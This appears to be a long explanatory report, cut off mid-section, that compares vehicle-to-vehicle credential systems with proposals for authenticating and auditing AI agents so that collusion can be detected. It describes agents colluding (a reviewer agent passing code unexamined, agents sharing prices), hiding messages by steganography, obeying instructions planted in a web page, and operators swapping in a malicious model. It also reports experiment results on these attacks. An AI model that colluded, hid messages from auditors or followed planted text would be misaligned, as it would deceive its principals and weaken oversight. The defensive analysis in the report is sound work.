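# Authenticating and auditing messages between AI agents to detect collusion

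## Signed messages between vehicles and between AI agents

Authenticating a message means establishing who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Auditing messages means reviewing a stored record of them for wrongdoing. Both have become practical concerns for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf and increasingly deal with one another, because a group of agents might coordinate against the people they serve. Traffic engineers face a similar problem with cars that broadcast their positions. They need a way to establish whether a message from an unknown car can be trusted, and a way to exclude that car if its messages turn out to be false. Their solution is public and detailed enough to assess how much of each part would work for agents.

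### A safety message on the road

In vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), vehicles, roadside units (fixed transmitters, for example at traffic lights) and other road users exchange short-range radio messages. In the US design, most messages between cars are basic safety messages.

A car equipped to communicate with other vehicles broadcasts messages up to ten times a second. In the US design, set out in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018), each message contains the time and the car's position, speed and recent path. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) adds heading, steering-wheel angle and vehicle size, and gives a typical radio range of 100 to 500 meters. When a specific event occurs, such as hard braking, the car attaches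 a second part to its next regular message. European cars instead use two separate messages, a periodic one for position and movement and another for events such as a traffic jam or emergency braking. Other vehicles can pass the European event message on over several hops.

The car also signs each message. A car coming up behind, whose driver cannot yet see around the bend, verifies the signature, evaluates the contents and decides whether to show a warning. In the applications Brecht and colleagues considered, a radio message alone could trigger a warning but never make the car brake. They therefore worried less about crashes than about bogus messages causing so many false alarms that annoyed drivers would switch the equipment off, since the system helps only if most vehicles take part. The danger is greater where vehicles react by themselves. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that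 a fake braking message could cause a collision in a platoon, a line of cars that drive closer together than would otherwise be safe. AI agents are more like the platoon than the driver with a warning light, since they often act on messages without a person checking them first.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The receiver's check depends on a pair of large numbers. The sending device generates a private key, which it keeps in protected hardware, and derives from it a public key, which anyone may have. Deriving the public key is quick, but the designers assume that working out the private key from it is impractical. Brecht and colleagues note that a large enough quantum computer would break this assumption.

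To sign a message, the device uses its private key and the message to calculate a short piece of data, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and the message has not changed since.

The receiver still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a given public key belongs to an approved holder. The certificate authority has its own key pair, so a receiver that knows the authority's public key can check the certificate of a car it has never encountered. That authority may hold a certificate from a higher one, and so on up to a root authority, which issues its own. A car with the root certificates installed at the factory can verify the certificates issued beneath them. The authorities and their rules for issuing,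 checking and withdrawing certificates make up a public-key infrastructure (PKI).

Web browsers use the same technology for a different purpose. *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, a training course that the US Department of Transportation recorded in 2020, explains that a shopper needs to know that a website belongs to a particular company, while a driver doesn't need to know who sent a message, only that the sender is entitled to send that kind of message. V2X certificates therefore contain permissions. An ordinary car may send basic safety messages, a police car may also ask traffic signals to change in its favor, and only a roadside unit may announce the signal timing. The pseudonym certificates that private cars use on the road omit the holder's identity.

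The other difference is that a car cannot look up whether a sender is trustworthy. It has too little time to ask a server, and it may go months without an internet connection. Everything it needs for the decision has to come with the message or already be in its memory. Most AI agents are online whenever they are working and could query a registry before they act, so checking a sender is easier for them.

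### From enrollment to revocation

The US infrastructure is the Security Credential Management System (SCMS). The European Union's counterpart is the EU Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS) Security Credential Management System (CCMS). The offices have different names, but a vehicle's credentials go through much the same steps in both systems: enroll, sign, check, report, investigate, and revoke.

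At enrollment the device receives a long-term certificate, which Brecht and colleagues compare to a passport. The device uses it to request the short-lived certificates with which it signs messages on the road, and never attaches it to a safety message. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (Chen, 2026) follows these requests through the SCMS and the CCMS. The certificate formats are now compatible, and the main differences are in the application process. In the SCMS, a registration authority checks the long-term certificate before forwarding the request. The CCMS has no registration authority, so the authority that issues the short-lived certificates asks the enrollment authority to confirm that the long-term certificate is valid.

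Vehicles then sign and check messages among themselves. If a car receives something implausible, such as a message from a vehicle that claims to be braking while its speed rises, it can send a misbehavior report containing the suspect messages to a misbehavior authority. That authority compares reports and decides whether the fault is serious enough to revoke the sender's credentials, which makes them unusable before they expire. According to USDOT, the registration authority stops supplying a revoked device with new certificates, and a certificate revocation list (CRL) identifies the existing ones that other vehicles should reject. ETSI (2021), the European telecommunications standards body, gives the European misbehavior authority the same duties in its security architecture for these systems.

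Anyone borrowing from V2X gets a working method for signing messages but, for reports and revocation, something closer to a careful design than a working system. Brecht and colleagues left the detection algorithms to other work. The USDOT course taught road operators at the end of 2020 that standard methods for handling misbehavior in the field did not yet exist. ETSI has since published a standard for the reports themselves, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), but its introduction notes that the EU's 2018 certificate policy deferred the requirements for the reporting system to a later release. Governance is uneven too. The EU has a central policy, and the European Commission runs a contact point that publishes the list of trusted root authorities on a website it still describes as a pilot. In the United States, an industry body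 called the SCMS Manager publishes the equivalent list, according to *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026). However, *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, found no common certificate policy in the US or Canada.

### Agents that write to one another

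A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages with other programs or people. It might book a flight, write software or negotiate a purchase. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. One model can run as many separate agents, each with its own user, memory and tools. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that these agents may deserve different treatment because they can behave differently.

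Agents exchange text over ordinary internet connections. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, singles out two protocols for the most common cases: A2A, which Google introduced, for messages between agents, and MCP for messages between agents and tools. The text can be plain English or structured data. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which agents begin in natural language and then negotiate a more compact format for the rest of the exchange. An agent's message can therefore contain almost anything, and it may go to a single recipient, whereas a vehicle's basic safety message has a few fixed fields and is broadcast to every receiver in range.

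Collusion here means coordination by a group of agents toward an aim that conflicts with the task or rules their principals set. For example, if a company has one agent write its software and another review it, the two could settle into approving the work without examining it, and each message between them might look routine.

Several features of agents make collusion hard to catch. Chan and colleagues observe that a company that deploys one agent does not see what its messages do to somebody else's agent. An agent can split a harmful task among sub-agents so that no single piece looks harmful. Agents that become better at cooperating may do so at the expense of everyone outside their coalition, including people. Chan and colleagues also ask, without offering an answer, whether a protocol could guarantee that messages contain no steganography (a second message hidden inside an innocent one).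 Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish figures on how their models behave after release, including collusion attempts between agents inside the company. Both works list collusion among many risks, and neither estimates how common it is.

### Proposals for certificates, identifiers and reports

Chan and colleagues give the fullest catalog of what they call agent infrastructure, meaning systems outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. Much of it has a counterpart in V2X. Their certification schemes would make, verify and revoke claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would identify one running instance and link to its certificates, and incident reporting would let agents report harmful events that involve other agents. As an example of how certification can fail, they cite TRUSTe, a company that often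 certified websites' privacy practices without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

Other proposals focus on identity and authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to delegate limited powers to an agent and leave an auditable trail. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes a registry of agents but is not a standard. Estonia plans to give agents personal identification codes, according to Gizmodo (*Estonia Is Giving AI Agents 'Personal Identification Codes'*).

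Two research groups have tested their proposals in experiments. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), agents held digital identities anchored on a shared ledger and used signed credentials to authenticate one another across organizations. The approach worked technically but ran into limits when the language model alone controlled the security steps, and the researchers plan to move the routing of credentials into conventional code. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes checks that run outside the model and compare an agent's model, approved tools and standing instructions with a trusted configuration. In the experiments, these checks blocked every attempt to swap the model or alter the instructions. Cars need such checks less because a car is not usually swapped for another after enrollment.

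The proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in August 2026, comes closest to pseudonym certificates. An agent would register with a third party and receive an identifier that reveals nothing about its principal to the other side of a transaction. If harm occurred, the third party could trace the agent to a responsible person. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate, as do Chan and colleagues.

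No published proposal appears to compare message authentication for AI agents directly with V2X credentials. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) connects the two fields differently, using AI agents to protect V2X networks. The license plate is a much weaker analogy, because it helps to find the owner after an accident but doesn't authenticate what the driver signals. V2X adds signed messages, reports from other road users and a way to exclude participants, all of which a defense against collusion seems to need.

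### The argument in seven premises

The case for carrying the vehicle scheme over to agents can take the form of an argument:

1. A checker can tie each message to its sender.
2. When needed, an authority can tie together the different names that one participant uses.
3. A checker can see from the messages that something is wrong.
4. Enough honest participants report what they see, with evidence that others can check.
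5. Revocation stops the participant.
6. The audit record, meaning the stored messages and actions that an auditor can inspect, contains the messages through which agents coordinate.
7. All this works for very large, open populations.

Conclusion: such a scheme would detect and stop collusion among AI agents.

The conclusion requires all seven premises. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all seven would hold together in slightly fewer than half. But the premises are not independent. A participant that can pose as many participants, contrary to premise 2, can also file many false reports, which undermines premise 4. The first two premises may be enough for a weaker conclusion, that a responsible person can be found after some harm has come to light. Finding that person is the main purpose of most proposals for agent identity.

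Vehicle networks also support some of the premises better than others. Van der Heijden and colleagues stress that the content of vehicle messages is highly predictable because it relates directly to physical events, which helps greatly with premise 3. One agent's request that another approve a piece of code has no comparable link to physical events. For premise 7, the designers of the SCMS planned for hundreds of millions of vehicles, but vehicles come from factories and pass certification first, whereas anyone with a copy of the software can start another agent. Premise 6 hardly arises in traffic. A false braking warning does damage only if other cars receive it, and any car that receives it can report it, but two colluding agents don't need anyone else to receive their messages.

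## What a signature on a message proves

Premise 1 requires a checker to identify the sender of each message. A valid signature shows only which private key was used to sign it. For a car, this nearly identifies the sender, because the key stays in one car. An AI agent is software, and it is often unclear what its key identifies.

### Authentication, truth and intent

Suppose a supplier's agent writes to a manufacturer's purchasing agent that the supplier has 400 pumps in stock at $90 each. The purchasing agent might check several things about this message.

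Authentication establishes who sent a message and that the message has not been altered (its integrity). Non-repudiation means that the sender cannot plausibly deny the message later, because the recipient can show the evidence to a third party such as an auditor. A shared password provides authentication but not non-repudiation, because the recipient also knows the password and could have written the message. A signature provides both if only the sender has the private key. Authorization concerns permission, in this case whether the supplier allowed the agent to quote prices.

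Even if all of this is in order, the pumps might not exist. Whether the message is true depends on what is in the warehouse, which no calculation on the message can establish. A wrong number doesn't prove intent to deceive either, because the agent may be relying in good faith on an outdated stock list. Agents can also collude through true messages. If two suppliers' agents tell each other what prices they are about to offer, and both then raise them, every statement they exchanged may have been accurate and authentic.

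### How a car signs

The current US standard for signing vehicle messages, IEEE 1609.2-2022, uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. Standards elsewhere, including the European one, often build on it, according to the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT, 2026). RIT also warns that the mainstream quantum-resistant replacements add too much overhead to be used easily in vehicle radio.

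The signature has value because of checks the authorities made much earlier. A device receives its enrollment certificate, the "passport", only after a configuration manager has confirmed to the enrollment authority that the device belongs to a certified type. Brecht and colleagues require this to happen in a secure environment. The device later requests operational certificates for use on the road. These include pseudonym certificates, as well as identification certificates for occasions when a car must identify itself, such as entering a restricted road. At enrollment, the authorities check the type of equipment but know nothing about the honesty of its future owner.

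The car's software can request a signature from the protected hardware but cannot read the private key, so someone who copies all the software still cannot sign as that car from somewhere else. However, the hardware signs whatever the car's computer sends it, and Brecht and colleagues left that computer's security out of their paper's scope.

A misbinding attack can also make a signed message appear to come from the wrong sender. Suppose Mallory copies Alice's public key and asks the authority for a certificate that assigns this key to Mallory. The request can succeed because Mallory signs it with her own enrollment key and never has to prove that she holds the private key for the new certificate. She still cannot sign anything with Alice's key, but she can take a message that Alice signed and replace Alice's certificate with her own. The signature matches the public key in Mallory's certificate,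 so the message appears to come from Mallory.

To prevent misbinding, the sender computes a hash (a short fingerprint of data) of the message and certificate together, then signs the hash. If anyone swaps the certificate, the receiver computes a different hash and the signature fails. Brecht and colleagues also considered making applicants prove that they hold the private key, as many internet protocols do. They decided against it, partly because receivers would have to trust that the authority had checked, and partly because someone who legitimately held two certificates for one key could still swap them. They regard misbinding as a minor threat to basic safety messages. It could matter more among agents, where one agent might get credit for another's signed work or payment.

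### A valid signature on a false position

An approved car could sign a message that gives its position as three meters from the true one. Three meters is most of the width of a traffic lane, so a car behind might place it in the wrong lane and give a false collision warning or miss a real danger. The message would still pass all the receiver's checks, because the certificate is genuine, the car has permission to send safety messages, and nobody altered this one on the way. An auditor could later prove that the car sent it. The signature would be valid whether the error came from a faulty antenna, a hacked computer or an owner who wanted other cars to keep clear.

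If the owner did it on purpose, the car is an insider, a participant that holds valid credentials and misuses them. Signatures keep out outsiders, because every receiver will discard a position broadcast by somebody who has a radio but no certificate. The designers of the SCMS never expected signatures to stop insiders. They listed authenticated bogus messages as a threat and left those to misbehavior detection and revocation.

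Colluding agents are usually insiders. The reviewing agent that passes its partner's code without examining it, for example, has a valid credential and the job of approving code, both given to it by the company, and it signs its approvals correctly. Its signatures become useful once something else has raised suspicion, because an investigator can then use them to identify whose approvals to examine. Whether the investigator can do so depends on what the agent's credential attests.

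### What agents' credentials attest

Cars sign every safety message they send, but neither A2A, the protocol for messages between agents, nor MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, requires anything similar.

The A2A protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to the reference site specification.website. An agent publishes a card, a file that lists its name, provider, address and skills, and the publisher may sign it. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that the signer first puts the card into a standard form, because the same card can have its fields in a different order or with different spacing. The verifier does the same before checking the signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional and that a client still has to decide whose signatures to accept. A valid signature shows that the card has not changed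 since the publisher signed it, but it doesn't cover the messages the agent sends afterwards. *AI Identity* points out that no third party confirms the description, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever card it likes.

The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and WorkOS (2026) still described it as current in September. Its optional authorization procedure uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts. When an agent asks a protected server for a file, the server first refuses and directs it to an authorization server. The user approves the request there, and the agent's software receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the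 file server to check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for that file server.

A server accepts a bearer token from whoever presents it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance (2026) warns that attackers can steal tokens from a client's storage or a server's logs. A token is therefore good evidence of what a user permitted but weaker evidence of who sent the request. It also provides little non-repudiation, because the server that received the token could have invented the request.

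SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, comes from data centers and identifies running programs, or workloads. Its companion software, SPIRE, inspects a program before issuing it a short-lived credential. SPIRE can check the user account the program runs under, the software image it started from and the cloud machine it is on. A rogue program on the same machine therefore cannot get another program's credential just by asking for it. *AI Identity* rates this system as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE attests which machine or container is running, not which model.

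A proposed addition, the WIMSE proof token, comes closest to what cars do. The agent signs each request with its private key, so a thief who intercepts the token cannot reuse it. *AI Identity* describes the signature as covering the type of request, the address, the time and a one-time number. A signature over those items alone would not protect the text of the message. In April 2026, the draft that applies these tokens to agents still had "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

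Delegation tokens identify the principal as well as the agent. In an on-behalf-of token, the authorization server names the user and the agent in separate fields, so a service can see that the agent is acting for the user. Each further delegation should narrow the agent's permissions. The approach fails when the first agent passes part of the job to a second, and the second to a third. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service trace such a chain back to a person.

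| Credential | What it attests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle pseudonym certificate | An approved device with certain permissions | Whether its messages are true |
| Signed A2A card | A publisher's description of an agent, unaltered | Whether the description is true, and who sends later messages |
| MCP access token | Permissions granted for one server | Who is presenting the token |
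| SPIFFE credential | A running program with registered properties | Which model it uses, and with what instructions |
| On-behalf-of token | A user's delegation to a named agent | Who acts after further delegation |

An agent's key can thus identify a running copy, an operator or a publisher, and a token can also identify the principal, but none of these credentials identifies the model. According to figures in *AI Identity*, only about 22 percent of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, and about 46 percent use shared keys for them. When several agents share a key, premise 1 fails because no record of the key's use can show which agent acted.

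### Copied keys, replaced models and planted text

An operator can start a hundred copies of an agent within minutes. If they all hold the same private key, their signatures are equally valid, and so are those of a stolen copy that includes the key. An auditor looking for coordination among the copies would see a single participant that appears to write to itself. (The reverse, one participant with many keys, is a Sybil attack.) *AI Identity* concludes that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an agent without tying it to hardware. Keeping the key in hardware stops a thief's copy from using it, but does less to constrain the operator, who can connect any number of programs to the one protected key. An auditor would need the operator to give every copy its own key.

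If the operator replaces the agent's model, perhaps to save money, the key and certificate stay the same, but the new model may be much more willing to collude. Ramil and colleagues describe how an operator could exploit this by building a good reputation with one model and then switching to a malicious one.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that includes the model's name and version and a hash of the agent's complete list of tools. A verifier recalculates the hash when the agent requests access and refuses access if the hash has changed. A coding agent that acquired a web browser would need a new certificate. For tools with secret code, the hash covers only the public description, so it stays the same if a vendor rewrites the code but not the description. The hash also deliberately excludes the agent's memory and conversations, which change constantly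 and can also alter its behavior.

A certificate that names a model doesn't prove that the model is running. Zhou suggests checking with special hardware or by replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model again on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If *n* replays reveal no discrepancy, the rate at which the agent detectably departs from its declared model is at most 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. With α at 5 percent, 100 clean replays put the limit at about 3 percent. That may be good enough for ordinary work, but collusion can be rare, and an agent that departs from its declared model in one exchange out of a hundred has about a 37 percent chance of passing 100 randomly chosen replays. Replay also suits some models better than others, since Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently nine models from seven providers reproduced their outputs.

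An agent can also sign a message that another party manipulated it into sending. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to recommend that supplier to every other agent, and complies. This is prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent did send the recommendations, and their signatures are valid. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because the supplier has used its authority without access to its key. Neither secure hardware nor a certificate that lists the model and tools helps, because the hardware, model and tools are all unchanged.

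Two agents that read the same web page containing planted text might send suspiciously similar messages without having coordinated. The operator of two agents that did coordinate could also blame such a page. Zhou proposes that agents record hashes of what they receive and produce, so that an investigator could find the step at which the planted text came in. This would make the operator's claim easier to check, as long as the record includes the material the agents read.

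### Fourteen attacks on simulated organizations

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* measured how much each kind of check contributes. It simulated eight organizations, each with its own certificate authority and five agents: admissions, financial aid, registrar, advising and a liaison for outside contacts. It tested 14 attacks, each in five wordings, and ran each wording three times on each of five language models. That made 75 trials per attack, apart from a few discarded because of software errors. Five judge models, four of which were also among the models tested, voted on whether the system had stopped each attempt.

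The researchers began without defenses and added four layers one by one. The first refused requests without a valid signature, and the second checked the sender's certificate. The third compared the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions. The fourth applied fixed rules whenever an agent used a database, such as letting one organization read another's records but not change them. A fifth layer kept a signed log but did not block anything.

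The table gives the percentage of attempts stopped as layers are added, for six of the attacks. The last row is the average for the eleven attacks run at every stage.

| Attack | No defense | + signature | + certificate | + configuration | + action rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
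| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Order to change another organization's records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Planted instructions | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Average of eleven attacks | 40 | 48 | 57 | 69 | 80 |

Across all 14 attacks, the share rose from 43 to 84 percent, but the researchers ran only two stages of three of the attacks and inferred the results of the other stages. Honest tasks succeeded about as often with the full system (92 percent) as without it (91 percent), and the checks took less than a millisecond per request.

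The scores of 100 percent mainly confirm that the code works, because a program that refuses every unsigned request will refuse every attacker who cannot sign. The trials with a replaced model do show why such checks belong outside the agent. Without them, nothing stopped the swap in any trial, because the substitute model carried out the assigned task. The rule against changing another organization's records stopped only 71 percent of attempts, because it took effect only when the agent called the database's write function. Against planted instructions, the choice of model mattered far more than any layer. Two models never resisted them, while another resisted them in 93 percent of trials.

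The simulation did not test the hardest cases involving keys, such as a stolen private key or a copied agent. It ran in a single process, so no signature crossed a network, and it included revoking a whole partner organization but never an individual agent. The configuration check relies on data from the agent's host computer, which an operator who controls the host could falsify. The operator is also the person best placed to replace a model overnight. The attacks ran on only two of the six agent frameworks and mostly on small models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so the rates may be quite different for current agents.

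The attack that the researchers labeled collusion was narrow. A single request combined a student's financial-aid data with grades from the registrar to build a profile. No layer changed the result by more than the 10 to 25 points that the researchers treat as noise. They had not expected a larger change, because an honest task involving both offices looks exactly the same. So they had the log flag any request that reads private data from two or more offices. This rule flagged the attack, but it also flags the honest task. It would miss two agents that each read from one office and then shared the data, because it checks each request separately.

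## One participant under many names

A signature ties a message to a key, but one participant can hold many keys. In V2X, each private car receives a supply of pseudonym certificates, each with its own key, so that nobody can track the car by its signatures. Premise 2 requires that an authority can still link these certificates to each other when it needs to.

### Why cars change certificates

Most private cars have a single registered owner, so a record of a car's movements is nearly a record of its owner's. If a car signed all its messages with one certificate, anyone with radio receivers around a city could group the messages by certificate and work out where the driver lives and works.

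A sender is anonymous if an observer cannot tell which member of a group sent a message. Pseudonymity is weaker, because the message has a label that hides the sender's identity but that the observer can recognize when it appears again. Two messages are unlinkable if the observer cannot tell whether they came from the same sender. Brecht and colleagues treat unlinkability as a matter of degree: the further apart in time and place a car sends two messages, the harder it should be to tell that one car sent both. With conditional linkability, the public cannot link the messages, but certain authorities can under agreed conditions, such as after a car has broken the rules.

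Cars make their messages harder to link by changing certificates often, perhaps every five minutes. An early US field test gave each certificate its own five-minute slot, or 105,120 a year. A car may need three years' worth in advance, so it would have had to store more than 300,000. Over 95 percent would have expired unused, since the average daily commute takes less than an hour. Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend that at least 20 certificates be valid at once, each for a week, and that a car hold enough for one to three years. At 20 a week, three years' supply is about 3,100. If a car reuses a certificate, an observer can link the messages only within that week.

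A car that changes certificates can still be tracked, because its messages contain its position, speed and dimensions. Khodaei (2020), in *The Key to Intelligent Transportation Systems*, tested mix-zones, areas such as intersections where cars encrypt their messages and change certificates. An eavesdropper could still match about 62 percent of old certificates with new ones in rush hour, and 73 percent at quieter times. When half the cars also helped broadcast decoy messages from nonexistent cars, the eavesdropper's success rate fell from about 68 to 18 percent. An agent's phrasing or repeated purchases could similarly make it recognizable.

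### One car posing as twenty

An attacker who takes over a car with 20 valid certificates can broadcast as 20 cars. In this Sybil attack, 20 signed warnings of a traffic jam seem to come from 20 drivers who agree. Khodaei adds that the attacker could also cast 20 votes wherever cars vote, such as on whether another car is misbehaving. Other drivers' equipment cannot tell from the certificates that they all belong to one car, because the certificates are designed to hide this. The designers of the SCMS knew of this risk and gave the authorities a way to recognize a car's certificates afterwards.

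### How linkage values work

Each pseudonym certificate contains a linkage value, a nine-byte number that looks random. Two separate organizations, the linkage authorities, each contribute a component. For certificate number *j* in week *i*, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each linkage authority picks a random 128-bit number for the car's certificates, the initial seed.
2. Every week, each linkage authority hashes its previous seed together with its own identifier to get a new one: seed(*i*) = H(ID ‖ seed(*i* − 1)). H stands for the first 16 bytes of a standard hash, SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Anyone who has one week's seed can calculate all later seeds but has no practical way to work out earlier ones.
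3. From the week's seed, each linkage authority calculates a pre-linkage value for each certificate: pre(*i*, *j*) = E(seed(*i*), ID ‖ *j*) ⊕ (ID ‖ *j*), cut to nine bytes. E is a standard encryption method, AES, with the seed as its key. Including *j* gives each of the week's certificates a different value.
4. The pseudonym authority, which issues the certificates, combines the two components, linkage value(*i*, *j*) = pre₁(*i*, *j*) ⊕ pre₂(*i*, *j*), and puts the result in the certificate.

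The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Someone who knows only 1011 cannot predict the result, because the other number could turn it into any four-bit number. A linkage authority therefore cannot recognize its own contributions in the finished certificates.

If both linkage authorities release their seeds for week *i*, any receiver can calculate the car's linkage values for that week and every later one, so one entry on a revocation list covers them all. The car's earlier messages remain unlinkable. Nine-byte linkage values rarely match by accident. Brecht and colleagues estimate that among 250 million cars, two certificates would share a value about once in 64 weeks.

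### Which authority knows what

The registration authority knows which car is requesting certificates but cannot read them, because the pseudonym authority encrypts them for the car. The pseudonym authority also adds a random offset to each public key before certifying it, so that the registration authority cannot recognize the keys it forwarded. The pseudonym authority sees the certificates but doesn't know which cars they are for, because the registration authority splits each car's request into requests for single certificates and shuffles them with other cars' requests, in batches of 10,000 or a day's worth in the trial system. Each linkage authority knows its own seeds but not the cars' identities or the finished certificates.

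Suppose the misbehavior authority receives reports about two certificates that were both used to announce an accident that never happened. It sends their linkage values to the pseudonym authority, which looks up the encrypted pre-linkage values behind them. The misbehavior authority then asks one linkage authority whether the two values it contributed belong to the same car. If they do, the misbehavior authority learns that one car used both certificates, but not which car. The same procedure can show whether two reports came from one car.

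None of these bodies could have found the link alone. If they pooled their records, however, they could track cars at will:

| Bodies that collude | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Pseudonym authority and registration authority | Which certificates each car received |
| Pseudonym authority and either linkage authority | Which certificates belong to the same car |
| Both linkage authorities | Which certificates belong to the same car |
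| Misbehavior authority and any of the others | More links than an investigation needs |

Brecht and colleagues therefore require separate organizations to run the authorities. They also recommend that the pseudonym and linkage authorities limit how many questions they answer, keep a log, and submit it to regular audits. These rules make abuse riskier, but cryptography cannot stop two organizations from sharing their records.

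Even one dishonest authority may learn too much. In *Protecting Vehicular Networks Privacy in the Presence of a Single Adversarial Authority*, Chen, Chang and colleagues consider a misbehavior authority that revokes a car once enough different cars have accused it. To count the accusers, it has to ask a linkage authority which certificates belong to the same car, and the answers also link certificates of innocent cars. A corrupt misbehavior authority could also invent accusations. If the threshold is three, it could obtain a car's seed by adding two fake accusations to a real one. Chen and colleagues propose that the linkage authority give the cars new random labels in every reply and add random noise to the counts. Brecht and colleagues leave open how much a linkage authority should disclose, and when.

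### Why someone has to issue the names

Linkage values connect the certificates that a car obtains through one enrollment. If the owner could enroll the car ten times under ten identities, the linkage values would not show that those identities belonged to the same car. The SCMS prevents this through its checks at enrollment, and it gives each device only one set of certificates for any period.

Without a trusted issuer of identities, it is much harder to tell whether two identities belong to different participants, as Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). A computer on a network encounters only identities, such as public keys, and never the participants behind them. To tell participants apart, it can trust an authority, test the identities itself, or rely on what others report.

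A test for separate participants must require something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time a computer needs for one. But a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest member can still pass as ρ members. The tests must also be simultaneous, or one computer can solve the puzzles one after another and collect any number of identities. Relying on existing members to vouch for new ones fails too, because if *q* vouchers are enough, *q* dishonest members can admit as many invented members as they like.

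Douceur concludes that a large network needs an authority to ensure that each participant has only one name, unless all participants have nearly equal resources and all test one another at the same moment. The authority may be implicit, like the organizations that allocate internet addresses. Agents will not have nearly equal resources, since one operator may have a laptop and another a data center. If a small firm's only agent can solve the puzzle or pay the deposit required for a name, a large company could do the same for thousands of names. Requiring a scarce resource for each name can therefore limit extra names, but it cannot ensure that each participant has only one.

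### Limiting a car to one name at a time

The simplest defense against a car with 20 names is to issue certificates whose lifetimes don't overlap. *SECMACE* (2017), a credential system for vehicles, enforces this when it issues them. If there are several issuers, a car could request a set from each, but issuers that compared records to prevent this could also track the car. *Security and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (2020) describes an alternative in which an identity provider gives the car an anonymous ticket that works once, at one issuer. The provider doesn't learn which issuer the ticket is for.

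Khodaei points out that an issuer running as several copies in the cloud has a similar weakness. A car that repeats its request may reach a different copy each time and receive a valid set from each. A shared database would prevent this but slow down issuing. Operators of large agent registries would probably face the same choice.

Secure hardware can also enforce the limit by signing with only one certificate at a time. A credential's cryptography can also restrict how often the holder uses it in a given period. The drawback of all these defenses is that many methods of changing certificates unobserved, including mix-zones, need several valid certificates at once. Certificates with short, consecutive validity periods also require the holder to store many of them or connect often to get new ones, though connecting often would be less of a problem for agents.

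### Agents are cheap to copy

Premise 2 holds for cars because each name traces back to one enrolled device and another device costs money, whereas another agent costs almost nothing. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that "proof of personhood", which uses biometrics or social connections to establish that an account belongs to a unique human, has no equivalent for agents. It suggests that model fingerprints, operator statements, or a deposit might establish uniqueness instead.

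Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database listed only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast someone could register agents, and people could post as agents themselves. The number of agents was therefore a poor guide to the number of people behind them, though the figures don't show how many owners meant to deceive anyone.

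One operator can manipulate a reputation system by, for example, having three agents praise a fourth. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains. In one breakdown, 81 percent of the rated agents that had a valid registration and offered a service had received feedback that the researchers flagged as coming from Sybil accounts.

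Giving each new agent little influence helps only if an operator can't create too many of them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a shared knowledge base in which every new agent starts with a minimum weight, *w*. An operator with *m* new agents has a combined weight of about *m* × *w*, which exceeds the weight of established members if *m* is large enough. The proposal therefore includes registration costs for each operator and limits on creating identities.

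### Key, operator, model and instructions

It is often unclear what makes two agents "the same". They may share a key, an operator, model weights (the numbers that training produces) or instructions, and each of these matters for a different reason.

A shared key, which makes two agents' messages indistinguishable, is easy to discover by comparing their certificates.

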